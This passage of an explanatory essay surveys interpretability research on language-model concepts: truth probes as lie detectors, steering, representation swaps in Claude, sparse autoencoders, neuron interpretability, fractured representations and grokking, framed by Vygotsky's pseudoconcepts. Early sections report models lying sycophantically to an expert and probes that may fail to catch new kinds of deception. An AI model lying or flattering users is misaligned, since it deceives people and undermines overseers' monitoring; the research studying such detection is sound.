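The scores near 0.55 suggest that truth probes would work poorly as lie detectors, but neither set contains clear cases of lying. Llama switched to the expert's answer only 8.5% of the time, and more often when it had been less confident, so it may sometimes have accepted the expert's opinion. If so, its activations would represent the new answer as true. The results were much the same when Ying and colleagues kept only the questions that Llama had first answered correctly, where every switch was to a false answer. We would expect this if Llama had been persuaded, but also if it was lying in a way that the probes couldn't detect.

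The labels in the expectation-inverted set are even more debatable. Someone who plays a liar and says something true has broken the rules of the game but hasn't lied. Because of these labels, a probe that followed truth should score close to 0, and one that followed the user's expectations close to 1. A score of about 0.55 fits neither, so the instruction to play a dishonest person probably changed how the activations registered truth.

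### Why a failed probe proves little

Such failures can occur even when a model has a common basis for truth. For example, suppose a layer has only two activations. The first is 1 for every true sentence and −1 for every false one, while the second depends on both whether the sentence is true and whether it contains "not".

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sentences | (1, 3) | (−1, −3) |
| Sentences with "not" | (1, −3) | (−1, 3) |

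A probe trained on the plain sentences might learn *w* = (1, 3), relying mostly on the second activation because it differs more between true and false sentences. It would give a plain true sentence a score of 10. With "not" added, it would score true sentences at −8 and false ones at 8, and so misclassify both. The first activation alone is a perfect general direction for truth, but the probe missed it because both activations tracked truth in its training sentences.

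In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found a real case much like this in Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model with 32 layers. They trained a probe on each layer using sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested it on sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". From layer 4 to layer 10, the probes were almost perfect on new plain sentences but had an AUROC close to 0 on negated ones. A probe that detected only whether the city and the country go together would behave exactly this way. In the middle layers, the probes handled negated sentences well.

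Poulis and colleagues also measured how much of the variation related to truth lay along a general direction and how much lay along a direction that reverses when a sentence contains "not". The shares were about 10% and 38% at layer 7, and about 33% each at layer 12. By the middle layers, the general direction had the larger share. At least for facts about cities, the model seems to begin with something like a pseudoconcept of truth, which gives the right answers for sentences without "not", and to compute truth itself a few layers later.

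A probe can also miss a general direction because it has thousands of numbers to adjust and can fit accidental features of its training set. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) reports that probes for deception and sycophancy transferred better to new datasets when they were restricted to a few directions, which the researchers found by having the model adopt different roles. The same information was available to the unrestricted probes, but they used it less effectively.

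### One direction or several

Ying and colleagues found a general direction by training one probe on all their sets together, including the lies. They conclude that directions of every degree of generality coexist, from those that work for a single kind of truth to those that work for all, and they call this range a "spectrum" in their title.

But a direction can work in every setting without reflecting a single concept. Suppose truth affects only the first activation in plain statements, giving (1, 0) for true and (−1, 0) for false, and only the second in replies to an expert, giving (0, 1) for true and (0, −1) for false. The direction (1, 1) separates true from false in both cases, but only because it adds two unrelated signals. This is like the learner's rule of calling a block "zum" if it is tall or red. Ying and colleagues suggest that their general directions may combine narrower ones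 in this way.

The researchers then erased from the activations everything that a linear probe could use to recognise one kind of truth, and trained new probes for the other kinds. Each new probe still worked perfectly on its own kind but transferred to only some of the others, and which ones depended on the kind that had been erased. By their estimate, the most important directions were those shared by three to six of the sets of statements, which is close to Wittgenstein's idea of family resemblance. However, a model wrote most of the statements, so some of the narrower directions may only reflect quirks in how it wrote each set.

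Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues had reached a more negative conclusion in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025). They trained probes on seven sets of questions, including general knowledge, biology and arithmetic. The probes transferred between similar sets, such as two on general knowledge, but mostly did badly elsewhere. Training on six sets didn't produce a good probe for the seventh, and neither did any weighted sum of the directions found by the six separate probes. Most pairs of directions were also close to perpendicular.

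The last point is the weakest part of their case. They measured the angle between two directions by its cosine,

(*w*<sub>A</sub> · *w*<sub>B</sub>) / (|*w*<sub>A</sub>| |*w*<sub>B</sub>|),

which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. The cosine gives every activation equal weight, including those that hardly vary. For example, (1, 5) and (1, −5) have a cosine of −0.92, so they point in nearly opposite directions. But if the second activation is almost the same for every sentence, both probes rank the sentences by the first activation and give nearly the same answers. In Llama, fewer than 100 dimensions out of 8,192 accounted for most of the variation.

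Ying and colleagues corrected for this with a version of the cosine that takes account of how the activations vary in the test data:

(*w*<sub>A</sub><sup>T</sup> Σ *w*<sub>B</sub>) / √((*w*<sub>A</sub><sup>T</sup> Σ *w*<sub>A</sub>)(*w*<sub>B</sub><sup>T</sup> Σ *w*<sub>B</sub>)).

Σ is a table of how much each activation varies and how much each pair varies together. The corrected measure accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The close fit is partly expected, because the formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test sentences, and a probe that scores those sentences similarly to one that works will also work. The result still means that two directions can be nearly perpendicular by the ordinary measure and follow the same distinction.

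The poor transfer that Azizian and colleagues found doesn't depend on how they measured angles, so it still needs an explanation. One difference is that their probes predicted whether the model's own answer was right. When a model makes an arithmetic mistake, its activations may contain no sign of it for a probe to find. Six sets of questions may also be too few. In 2024, Junteng Liu and colleagues found that probes trained on a single dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on new ones, but that probes trained on more than 40 varied datasets transferred well.

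The two studies' results are more alike than their titles suggest. A single probe that Azizian and colleagues trained on all seven sets did only slightly worse than separate probes trained on each. Ying and colleagues warn that even a very broadly trained probe may miss a new kind of deception. Both found that a probe can cover many kinds of truth if its training includes them, but is unreliable on kinds that its training leaves out. They disagree mainly about whether this unreliability means that the model has no general notion of truth, a conclusion that doesn't follow.

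### Unfamiliar wording and harder questions

Researchers can avoid some of this ambiguity by training a new probe on the new kind of sentence. If the new probe also fails, the reason can't be that it learned the wrong direction from a different kind of sentence. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) did this in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, using altered versions of true and false statements. They added typing errors, negated the statements, translated them into French and Spanish, or changed the word order to imitate Yoda from *Star Wars*.

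They measured how unfamiliar the altered text was to a model by its *perplexity*. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain about each word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. On the simplest statements, the probes started with an AUROC of at least 0.96, and their scores fell as perplexity rose. Scores fell about as steeply on questions that the model could answer correctly. With one type of probe, they fell most steeply in the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B.

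Negation did not hurt the probe's performance once it had trained on negated statements. This confirms that earlier failures with "not" came from the probes, not the models.

Haller and colleagues conclude that models separate true from false partly by superficial resemblance to their training text. A simpler explanation for the results with typing errors is that an error can make it unclear which city a sentence is about. Someone who can't read a sentence can still have the concept of truth. The rearranged sentences are better evidence, since people can follow Yoda's word order without much trouble, but the study did not test people on the same material. The experiment may therefore show more about how well models recognise what a sentence says than about their concept of truth.

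Probes can also fail on harder questions. Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on single facts worked on pairs of facts, but not on counting statements, such as the claim that exactly two of five listed cities are in Germany. A probe trained on these counting statements reached an AUROC of 0.82, while one trained on a version with only two cities scored 0.57. Probes trained on sums with one operation also did much worse on sums with two or three. In some of these cases, the model had probably not computed the answer by the end of the sentence, so its activations contained little for any probe to detect.

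Asking the model whether a statement was correct, instead of just presenting it, also changed the direction. For simple facts, the new direction was nearly perpendicular to the old one. Yet asking the question helped probes trained on arithmetic work on facts. The four models in this study were small, with at most 9 billion weights, so larger ones may handle the harder statements better.

### Whether models use the truth direction

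Ying and colleagues also tried to *steer* a model, by adding a multiple of a truth direction to the activations while the model was running. They used Llama 3.1 8B and 1,024 factual questions, each with a correct answer and a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. For each question, they measured

log *P*(correct answer) − log *P*(wrong answer)

before and after the change. Directions specific to one domain raised this number by 0.05 on average, which makes the correct answer about 5% more probable relative to the wrong one. The general direction lowered it by 0.07, making the correct answer about 7% less probable in the same sense. The effects were larger on questions where the model already favoured the correct answer, and they rarely changed which answer it preferred.

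The direction that best covered every kind of truth could be read from the activations, but pushing the activations along it didn't make the model more accurate. Ying and colleagues suggest that general directions may be useful for monitoring a model but not for controlling it. The test favours the narrower directions, because all the questions were factual, while the general direction also reflected sycophancy. The direction specific to sycophancy lowered accuracy even more. The experiment didn't find a general representation of truth that the model uses, but it doesn't rule one out, because the effects were small and only one model was tested.

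Post-training also seems to alter the relation between truth and sycophancy. Probes trained on four kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the pretrained-only versions of Llama 70B and 8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the post-trained versions. Ying and colleagues propose that this change may explain why chatbots are more sycophantic than the models they are built from. The two changes occur together, but the experiment doesn't show that one causes the other. In two models from another family, Qwen, the gap appeared only when the researchers trained the probes with a different setting. It is safer to test a probe again after each round of training the model.

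### Similarity judgments like people's

Many everyday concepts, such as furniture, lack the sharp yes-or-no boundary that a probe for truth can learn from. Researchers can instead test whether concepts that people find similar are also close together in a model's activations.

In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a reverse dictionary task to read concepts from a model's activations. They gave Llama 3 70B example descriptions, each followed by the word it described, then a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite". They recorded the activations just before the model produced the word. With 24 examples, the model gave the exact word 89% of the time. The activations therefore represent the description's meaning more than any particular word, which helps distinguish the meanings of words like "bat".

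The model also relied on its other concepts to correct a misleading example. When Xu and colleagues paired a description with a random letter and then asked about the same description, the model repeated the letter. As they added correct examples for other concepts, the model increasingly gave the right word.

They compared the distances between these representations with several kinds of human judgment. The table also shows results for FastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector.

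| Test | Llama 3 70B | FastText |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with people's ratings of how similar two words are | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Agreement with people on the odd one out of three objects | 52% | 43% |
| Objects placed in the category that people chose | 91% | 78% |

Random guessing would score 33% on the odd-one-out test, and because people disagree, no model could score above about 68%. The representations could also predict how people rate objects on scales such as the speed of animals, with a correlation above 0.5 for 48 of the 52.

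The model differed most from people when the people had judged by colour or texture. Xu and colleagues also caution that models may not use these representations when writing ordinary text, so the similarities don't show how a model will apply a word.

Xu, Peng and colleagues had earlier found a similar gap between sensory and other concepts in *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), which compared how GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and people rated 4,442 words on the same scales. On scales such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine something is, the median correlation with human ratings was 0.64 for GPT-3.5 and 0.77 for GPT-4. On scales for the senses and movements involved in experiencing something, it was 0.35 and 0.57. GPT-4, which had also trained on images, improved most on scales related to vision. The two models differed in other ways too, so the images may not be the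 reason. If they are, the gap has probably narrowed further in current models.

A gap of this kind doesn't show that a model lacks the concept. Someone blind from birth learns about colours mostly by inference and may know less than sighted people about the colour of tomatoes, but still has the concept of a tomato.

Even a perfect match with human similarity judgments would not show that a model has a concept rather than a pseudoconcept. Resemblance holds a complex together, so a child who groups things by resemblance could agree with adults about how similar any two things are. The category test assigned each object to the category whose average member was closest to it. This method uses no definition and has no single reason for including every member, yet its assignments matched people's 91% of the time.

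The difference between a concept and a pseudoconcept appears only where resemblance and membership conflict. A whale looks more like a shark than like a mouse, even to people who know that whales are mammals. A model that matched their similarity judgments would therefore place the whale close to the shark, whether or not it could disregard the resemblance when a question required it to. A better test would describe an invented sea creature that has fins and a tail and feeds its young on milk, then ask what else is likely to be true of it. A model that goes by resemblance should expect gills, while one with the concept of a mammal should expect lungs.

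## Changing representations to see what they do

To test whether a model uses what a probe detects, researchers *intervene* by changing the model's activations while it processes the same question. If a pattern of activations works as the model's concept of a mammal, removing it should disrupt the model's answer about whether a whale has lungs but not its answer about the capital of France.

### Steering, ablation and swapping

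Suppose a layer has three activations, and for some prompt they are *h* = (5, 1, 2). The first tracks spiders, the second tracks ants, and the third has to do with grammar. Researchers can change this pattern in three main ways.

| Method | What researchers do | New activations |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Add a multiple of a direction, here 4 × (0, 1, 0) | (5, 5, 2) |
| Ablation | Remove everything along a direction, here (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 2) |
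| Swapping | Exchange the amounts along two directions | (1, 5, 2) |

In a real model, each direction usually involves thousands of activations. If *v*<sub>s</sub> and *v*<sub>a</sub> are the directions for spider and ant, and *h* contains the amounts *c*<sub>s</sub> and *c*<sub>a</sub> of them, the swap is

*h*′ = *h* + (*c*<sub>s</sub> − *c*<sub>a</sub>)(*v*<sub>a</sub> − *v*<sub>s</sub>).

In the example, this adds 4 × (−1, 1, 0) and leaves the grammar unchanged. Researchers can also record the activations from a prompt about ants and copy them into a run on a prompt about spiders. But copying a whole layer carries over every difference between the two prompts, including irrelevant ones.

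A wrong answer after steering or ablation can be hard to interpret, because the change may have produced activations unlike any that occur normally and disrupted the network's processing. Swapping one representation for another is more informative because the hypothesis being tested then predicts a particular new answer.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 Anthropic study, describes such a swap in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is".

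1. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the researchers calculated a direction that tends to make the model more likely to write that word, either immediately or later. They averaged over a thousand ordinary texts, so that the direction would not depend on any one context.
2. They checked which of these directions were active as the model read the prompt. "Spider" was active in the middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.
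3. They exchanged the amounts of "spider" and "ant" throughout the prompt and let the model finish.
4. The model's top answer changed from 8 to 6, the number of legs on an ant.

Across 50 questions with an unspoken middle step like this one, the swap produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in a smaller model, Haiku 4.5. To check whether the "spider" direction worked only because it overlapped with the direction for "8", the researchers also swapped the numbers directly. Swapping the animals took effect earlier in the network than swapping the numbers, so the model seems to have used the animal to work out the number.

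A concept should also be useful for more than one question. Replacing France with China changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. The researchers then tried 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. The swap gave the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Most failures occurred where the original word's direction was only weakly active, so the model may have represented those concepts in some other way. For countries, at least, one representation combines with many questions, which is close to what Evans required.

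Swaps can also test which parts of what a probe detects affect the answer. For 90 questions, the researchers built a probe for the unspoken step and split its direction into two parts. One part, a combination of up to 25 word directions, accounted for only about 10% to 15% of the probe's variance, but swapping it alone changed the answer as predicted 61% of the time. Swapping the other part did so 28% of the time, and only 6% when the researchers also held the word directions fixed. Most of what the probe detected was information about the concept that had little effect on the answer.

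### When a model uses a concept in one task but not another

In one experiment, the researchers replaced the model's direction for "Spanish" with its direction for "French" while it processed a Spanish passage. The model then identified the passage as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The direction for "Spanish" was active in every task, but the model relied on it only for some of them.

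As with Vygotsky's schoolchild, who knew many brothers but could not say what a brother was, one ability works without the other. This complicates the test of whether a model's definition of a word agrees with its use. The two may agree because both depend on one representation, or because training made two separate representations fit the same texts. People may not be very different, since a fluent Spanish speaker can write a sentence without thinking of the word "Spanish".

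Changing the format of a task can produce a similar split. If a prompt gives a few examples such as "hot, cold" and "big, small", certain parts of a model produce a vector, called a *function vector*, that causes it to give opposites. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) found that function vectors for the same concept were nearly perpendicular when one came from open-ended questions and the other from multiple-choice ones. Other vectors in the models represented the concept more consistently across formats, but they were not the ones driving performance. If the models had a real concept, the same representation should both stay consistent across formats and cause the right answers.

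Some concepts seem to lack even a stable representation. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) found consistent vectors for "antonym" and "category" but none for "previous" and "next". The lack of these vectors hindered the models on puzzles about letter sequences. Someone might still understand "next" in the alphabet, a queue and a calendar without using exactly the same mental process for each. But if nothing connects those uses, learning about one won't help with the others.

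### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers can only swap concepts they have thought of. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small extra network that searches a model's activations for candidate concepts, called *features*, without a list to start from. It tries to rebuild each pattern of activations *h* from a few features:

*ĥ* = *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*<sub>F</sub>*d*<sub>F</sub>.

Here *b* is a fixed starting point, each *d* is a direction of length 1, and each *f* is the strength of that feature, which can't be negative. Training reduces

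|*h* − *ĥ*|² + *λ*(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*<sub>F</sub>).

The first term penalises an inaccurate copy. The second penalises using many features, with a weight *λ* that the researchers choose. There can be far more features than activations, because a network can represent many concepts along overlapping directions as long as few of them are active at once. This is called *superposition*. People or other models then name each feature based on the texts that activate it most.

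In 2024, researchers trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Many features responded to the same thing in several languages and in images, although the autoencoders had been trained only on text. They responded both to examples of a thing and to abstract discussion of it, and steering with them changed the model's behaviour in ways that matched their names. More recent experiments, which replace one concept's representation with another's, support the idea that languages share concepts. When Sonnet 4.5 was asked for the opposite of "small" in Chinese, replacing the English directions for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer" changed its Chinese answer from "big" to "long".

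A Chinese word, an English word and a photograph look almost nothing alike, so a feature that responds to all three can't depend on appearance. This rules out the simplest kind of complex. The feature might still depend on different associations in different cases, as with the one that responded to both trains and wormholes.

Larger autoencoders often split a feature into several narrower ones, which makes it harder to treat features as the model's own concepts. Researchers choose the number of features, so a split may reflect their choice more than anything in the model.

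But some splits correspond to a real difference in how the model works. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that both seemed to mean "green". The same kinds of text activated them, and both made words for green more likely. When researchers asked the model for the colour of grass, it answered "green", and both features were active. Suppressing one feature changed the answer to "red", but suppressing the other didn't change it. The second feature was connected to the numerical codes programmers use for colours. When the researchers asked for the code for green and suppressed this feature, the model gave the code for blue.

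These two features are a small-scale version of Vygotsky's problem. A feature's extension is roughly what activates it, and these two had similar extensions but different functions. In another test, on ten groups of similar-looking features, Claude Opus 4.7 had to judge which feature in each group would change a given answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5, it scored 0.46 when it saw only the texts that activated each feature. Adding the words each feature promoted and the later features it connected to improved the score to 0.36. Anthropic presents these results as preliminary. The two "green" features may not be a fault, since a person can also know what green looks like and separately memorise its code.

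Features can also fail to respond where they should. For example, a feature for words beginning with S might respond to "sand" and "seven" but not "short". The penalty on using features can cause this. Suppose that beginning with S adds 1 to one activation and meaning "short" adds 1 to another. To copy both activations, two separate features would each need a strength of 1, for a total penalty of 2*λ*. A single feature pointing along both activations makes an equally good copy with a strength of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41*λ*. The autoencoder therefore does better if its feature for "short" also includes the information about the first letter. The S feature then looks like a rule with arbitrary exceptions, even if the model itself represents every initial S in the same way.

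Sparse autoencoders can find nameable features even in networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The input text already has structure, and a random network may preserve much of it. If every "green" produces similar activations, an autoencoder can find a feature for "green" in them. Some features from trained models clearly reflect something the model learned, but the usual overall scores for autoencoders often don't distinguish these from features found in random networks. A nameable feature is therefore weak evidence of a concept until an intervention shows that it affects the model's answers.

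### The return to single neurons

Researchers turned to autoencoders partly because single neurons had seemed impossible to interpret. A neuron is one unit in a layer, and it computes a number that sets how strongly it adds its own fixed vector to the model's activations. One neuron in an early image network responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. In 2023, a project at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of the neurons in a language model, even by its most generous measure.

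Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who started that project, has since changed his mind. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), he estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs. These figures are preliminary and depend on the cutoff below which activations are ignored and on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

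Cammarata thinks that most neurons that seem to detect unrelated things started with one thing and extended to others during training. For instance, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" later also detected "diy", and then "do it yourself". This closely resembles Vygotsky's chain complex. The first link is spelling and the second is meaning, so "iy" and "do it yourself" share neither. The things such a neuron detects are linked rather than arbitrary, but they have no single basis.

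*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested the claim on another Qwen model. Switching off the weakest 92% of neuron activations in the part of the model studied raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. Given a short description of a neuron, another model could distinguish passages that activated it from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, though, and passages about other shipwrecks would be a harder test of the *Titanic* neuron.

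It is still unclear how far these results generalise. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the switching-off test on 23 open models. Larger models needed more neurons for each word, but a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks whether the descriptions would still hold on unfamiliar inputs, where a concept and a pseudoconcept are most likely to give different results.

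Researchers at Anthropic have reached similar conclusions by looking at what neurons add to a model's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases sampled. Three months earlier, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026), also from Anthropic, had described neurons as contributing to several features at a time. That paper studied a single-layer model, which may have less room to give each concept its own neurons.

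One of Shone and Dunlap's examples shows why a neuron with one function need not represent one concept. A neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" both when the text is about the Gospel writer and when it is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. The neuron's function is easy to describe, but the Gospel writer and the program share only a name, like the Smiths in Vygotsky's comparison.

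Even a neuron that responds to exactly one property may be part of a pseudoconcept. If a network had wrongly learned that "zum" means red, it might have a neuron that responds only to red, and the mistake would be in how the network connects that neuron with the word. A network could also have a good concept without a single neuron for it, because many neurons can represent it together. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, though most of those neurons were related to the fact.

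Interpretable neurons are still useful, because they make it easier to trace how a model reaches an answer. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues found small sets of neurons that represent the step from a city to its state in questions about state capitals. Steering these neurons could change the model's answer. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that neurons steer models about as well as specially trained directions do, but usually detect harmful text less well than trained classifiers.

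### Two networks that draw the same skull

The closest experimental parallel to a pseudoconcept comes from much simpler networks. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that produce the same picture of a skull. Each network takes the position of a point as input and outputs the colour of that point, so the picture shows the network's output for every input.

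The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents, and the program altered the networks behind them to make the next generation. Visitors had no set target and chose whatever interested them. The second network had the same arrangement of neurons but started with new random weights. The researchers trained it to copy the skull by the usual method of gradually reducing its errors, until the two pictures looked identical.

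Each neuron also produces a number for every point, so the researchers could draw its output as a picture. In the bred network, the left and right sides of these pictures match from an early layer onwards, and different neurons shape the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the copy, the neurons produce an irregular patchwork, and the two sides match only in the final picture.

They then varied individual weights. In the bred network, one weight opened and closed the mouth, another made the skull wink, and most changes preserved the symmetry. In the copy, changing any weight distorted the picture in ways that made no sense for a skull, and almost always broke the symmetry.

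Kumar and colleagues call the copy's organisation a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because separate parts of the network do what one part could do, such as drawing each side of the face. It is entangled because things that should vary independently affect one another. Vygotsky's complexes have both faults, because different members belong for different reasons and the child has not yet separated the relevant feature from the others.

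Changing a weight is also like an experimenter showing someone that a guess about the "mur" blocks is wrong. Only someone who used a single idea to group the blocks gives up the whole group. In the bred network, most weight changes affect both sides of the skull together because both sides depend on the same weights. In the copy, nothing makes the two sides change together.

The skull is an even harder case than Vygotsky's. A new block can expose a pseudoconcept, but the two networks give the same colour at every point in the picture, so no question about the picture would distinguish them. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the general point that two representations can agree on everything we observe and still respond differently to interventions. The networks might differ at points beyond the edge of the picture, but someone who saw only the picture would have no reason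 to suspect it.

Kumar and colleagues tested whether the copy contained the same orderly components, spread across its neurons so that each neuron looked disorganised. They looked for such components with a standard statistical method, and also changed many weights at once in random directions. The copy's skull still became distorted, while the bred skull still varied in meaningful ways. However, the bred network they chose for the comparison may have been unusually well organised. They found similar results with two more pictures from Picbreeder, but earlier work had already shown that Picbreeder's networks tend to be well organised. The comparison is good evidence that identical behaviour can hide very different organisation, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training produces the worse kind.

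### From the skull to language models

The network that copied the skull had to learn only one picture, so learning that faces are symmetrical helped it little. A language model encounters most concepts in a huge variety of contexts, which should reduce fracturing. Greater variety led Uselis and colleagues' image networks to represent colour and shape as separate parts. Kumar and colleagues accept that training on many skulls might have unified the two sides, but they didn't test this.

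Their evidence from language models is mostly indirect. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but failed with chickens, ducks and geese, although the sum was the same. GPT-4 got both right. It may have learned a single method of adding, or just seen enough examples with each kind of object. GPT-4o could replace every second number in a list but made mistakes when doing the same with the words of a sentence. Each of these tests used only three attempts. The sentence was also harder, because changing "I" to "you" normally requires changing "am" as well.

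Their examples from inside models are more direct. A network trained on Othello had learned many narrow rules about particular squares where a few general ones would do. Claude added 36 and 59 partly by estimating that something near 40 plus something near 50 is about 92. That estimate alone can't produce exactly 95, so the model must have combined it with something more precise. People also use several methods for one sum and check one against another. Having several methods is a problem mainly when they don't work together, because correcting one then leaves the others wrong.

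Kumar and colleagues expected fractured concepts to do the most damage at the frontiers of knowledge, where there is little data. The proofs of 2026 count against this, at least in mathematics, because models combined ideas in ways no training text contained. Epoch AI's finding that models doing research mostly reuse existing ideas fits the prediction better.

The swaps in Claude suggest that changing representations is a better way to look for fractures than waiting for mistakes. A single change from France to China changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent, so those answers share a representation. Separate representations of France for each kind of question would have needed separate changes. Replacing Spanish with French changed what the model said about a passage but not the language it wrote in, so those two abilities are at least partly separate.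 Sonnet 4.5 therefore seems to have some unified concepts and some divided ones, and researchers would have to test each concept across many of its uses to tell which it is.

Kumar and colleagues think the order of learning explains much of the difference between the skulls. Among the ancestors of the bred skull, symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th steps, before anything looked like a face, so every later change built on it. The copy was trained to match the finished picture from the start. The breeding method can't fully explain the difference, because in earlier experiments the same breeding program produced more bloated networks when it was given a target picture. Language models also learn many things at once that people learn in sequence. A model that is trained on calculus before it can add reliably might learn a separate way of adding for calculus, and would have to merge the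 two methods later.

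## How concepts change during training

Swapping representations shows how a finished model works, but Vygotsky thought that how a concept developed was the better guide. In *An Experimental Study of Concept Development*, he argues that outward features alone hardly ever distinguish a pseudoconcept from a concept, so one has to ask how each developed. A whale looks like a fish, but its ancestry makes it a mammal. Similarly, a child's set of triangles can contain exactly the right blocks and still be a pseudoconcept because of how the child built it.

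During training, developers often save copies of a network's weights, called *checkpoints*, which let researchers test the network as it was at many stages. Pythia, a family of open language models, comes with 154 checkpoints, from step 0 to step 143,000, where a step is one adjustment of the weights. Researchers can give every checkpoint the same test without teaching it anything, whereas a child who takes the block test at six may remember it at seven.

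### From memorising to calculating

In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues described networks that learned their training examples perfectly but succeeded on new ones only after much more training. This delayed generalization is called *grokking*. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happened inside such a network.

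The network's task was to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, like addition on a clock with 113 hours. For example, 100 + 20 gives 7. The researchers trained the network repeatedly on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

Accuracy on the training pairs soon reached 100%. Accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training pairs), then rose to nearly 100%. For most of those 10,000 epochs, a test using only training pairs could not have distinguished this network from one that could add.

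The finished network treats each number as a position on a circle.

1. It converts *a* and *b* into the sines and cosines of *wa* and *wb*. Here *w* = 2π*k*/113, and *k* is the number of times that the numbers from 0 to 112 go round the circle. The network used five values of *k*: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
2. It combines them using rules from trigonometry, such as cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*). This amounts to turning by *a* and then by *b*. A sum above 112 simply carries on round the circle.
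3. It gives each possible answer *c* the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct.
4. It adds up the scores for all five values of *k*. With only one value, some wrong answers would score 0.998, but an answer that comes that close on one circle does worse on the others.

When Nanda and colleagues removed any of these five frequencies from the output, the predictions got much worse. Removing everything else improved them slightly. The network therefore gets every sum right for the same reason, as Vygotsky required of a true concept, but it can't do anything else with numbers.

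Once the researchers knew the method, they used two measures of loss to look for it earlier in training. *Restricted loss* is the error when only the five frequencies remain in the output, so it falls as the general method improves. *Excluded loss* is the error on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed from the output, so it rises as the network stops relying on memorised answers.

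| Epochs | Answers | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Training pairs become correct | Stays high | Falls |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Little change | Starts to fall | Rises |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | New pairs become correct | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The general method had been forming for about 8,000 epochs before accuracy jumped. The jump came as the network lost its memorised answers. Nanda and colleagues attribute this to *weight decay*, which keeps shrinking the weights during training. The general method works with smaller weights than memorisation does, so weight decay favours it even when both give the right answers. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, the networks did not grok. With enough training data, they became accurate on both the training pairs and the new pairs at the same time.

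Vikrant Varma and colleagues later explained grokking as a competition between a memorising mechanism and a more efficient general one. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, their account correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network can go back to memorising when training continues on far fewer examples. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) reports that some researchers suspected grokking happened only in transformers, until others found it in different kinds of network.

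The memorised sums are a poor match for a pseudoconcept. A child who groups triangles by resemblance can place a triangle they have never seen in the group, but the early network failed on any new pair of numbers. Vygotsky also thought that a pseudoconcept contains the "kernel" of the later concept, but the network's general method developed alongside the memorised answers and then replaced them.

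### Broad categories before fine ones

Most words belong to a system of categories, so the order in which a network learns them may matter too. In *Semantic Cognition* (2004), Timothy Rogers and James McClelland studied a network that learned facts such as "a canary can fly." It first separated plants from animals, then birds from fish, and later one bird from another. They called this *progressive differentiation* and compared it with evidence that infants make some broad distinctions before finer ones.

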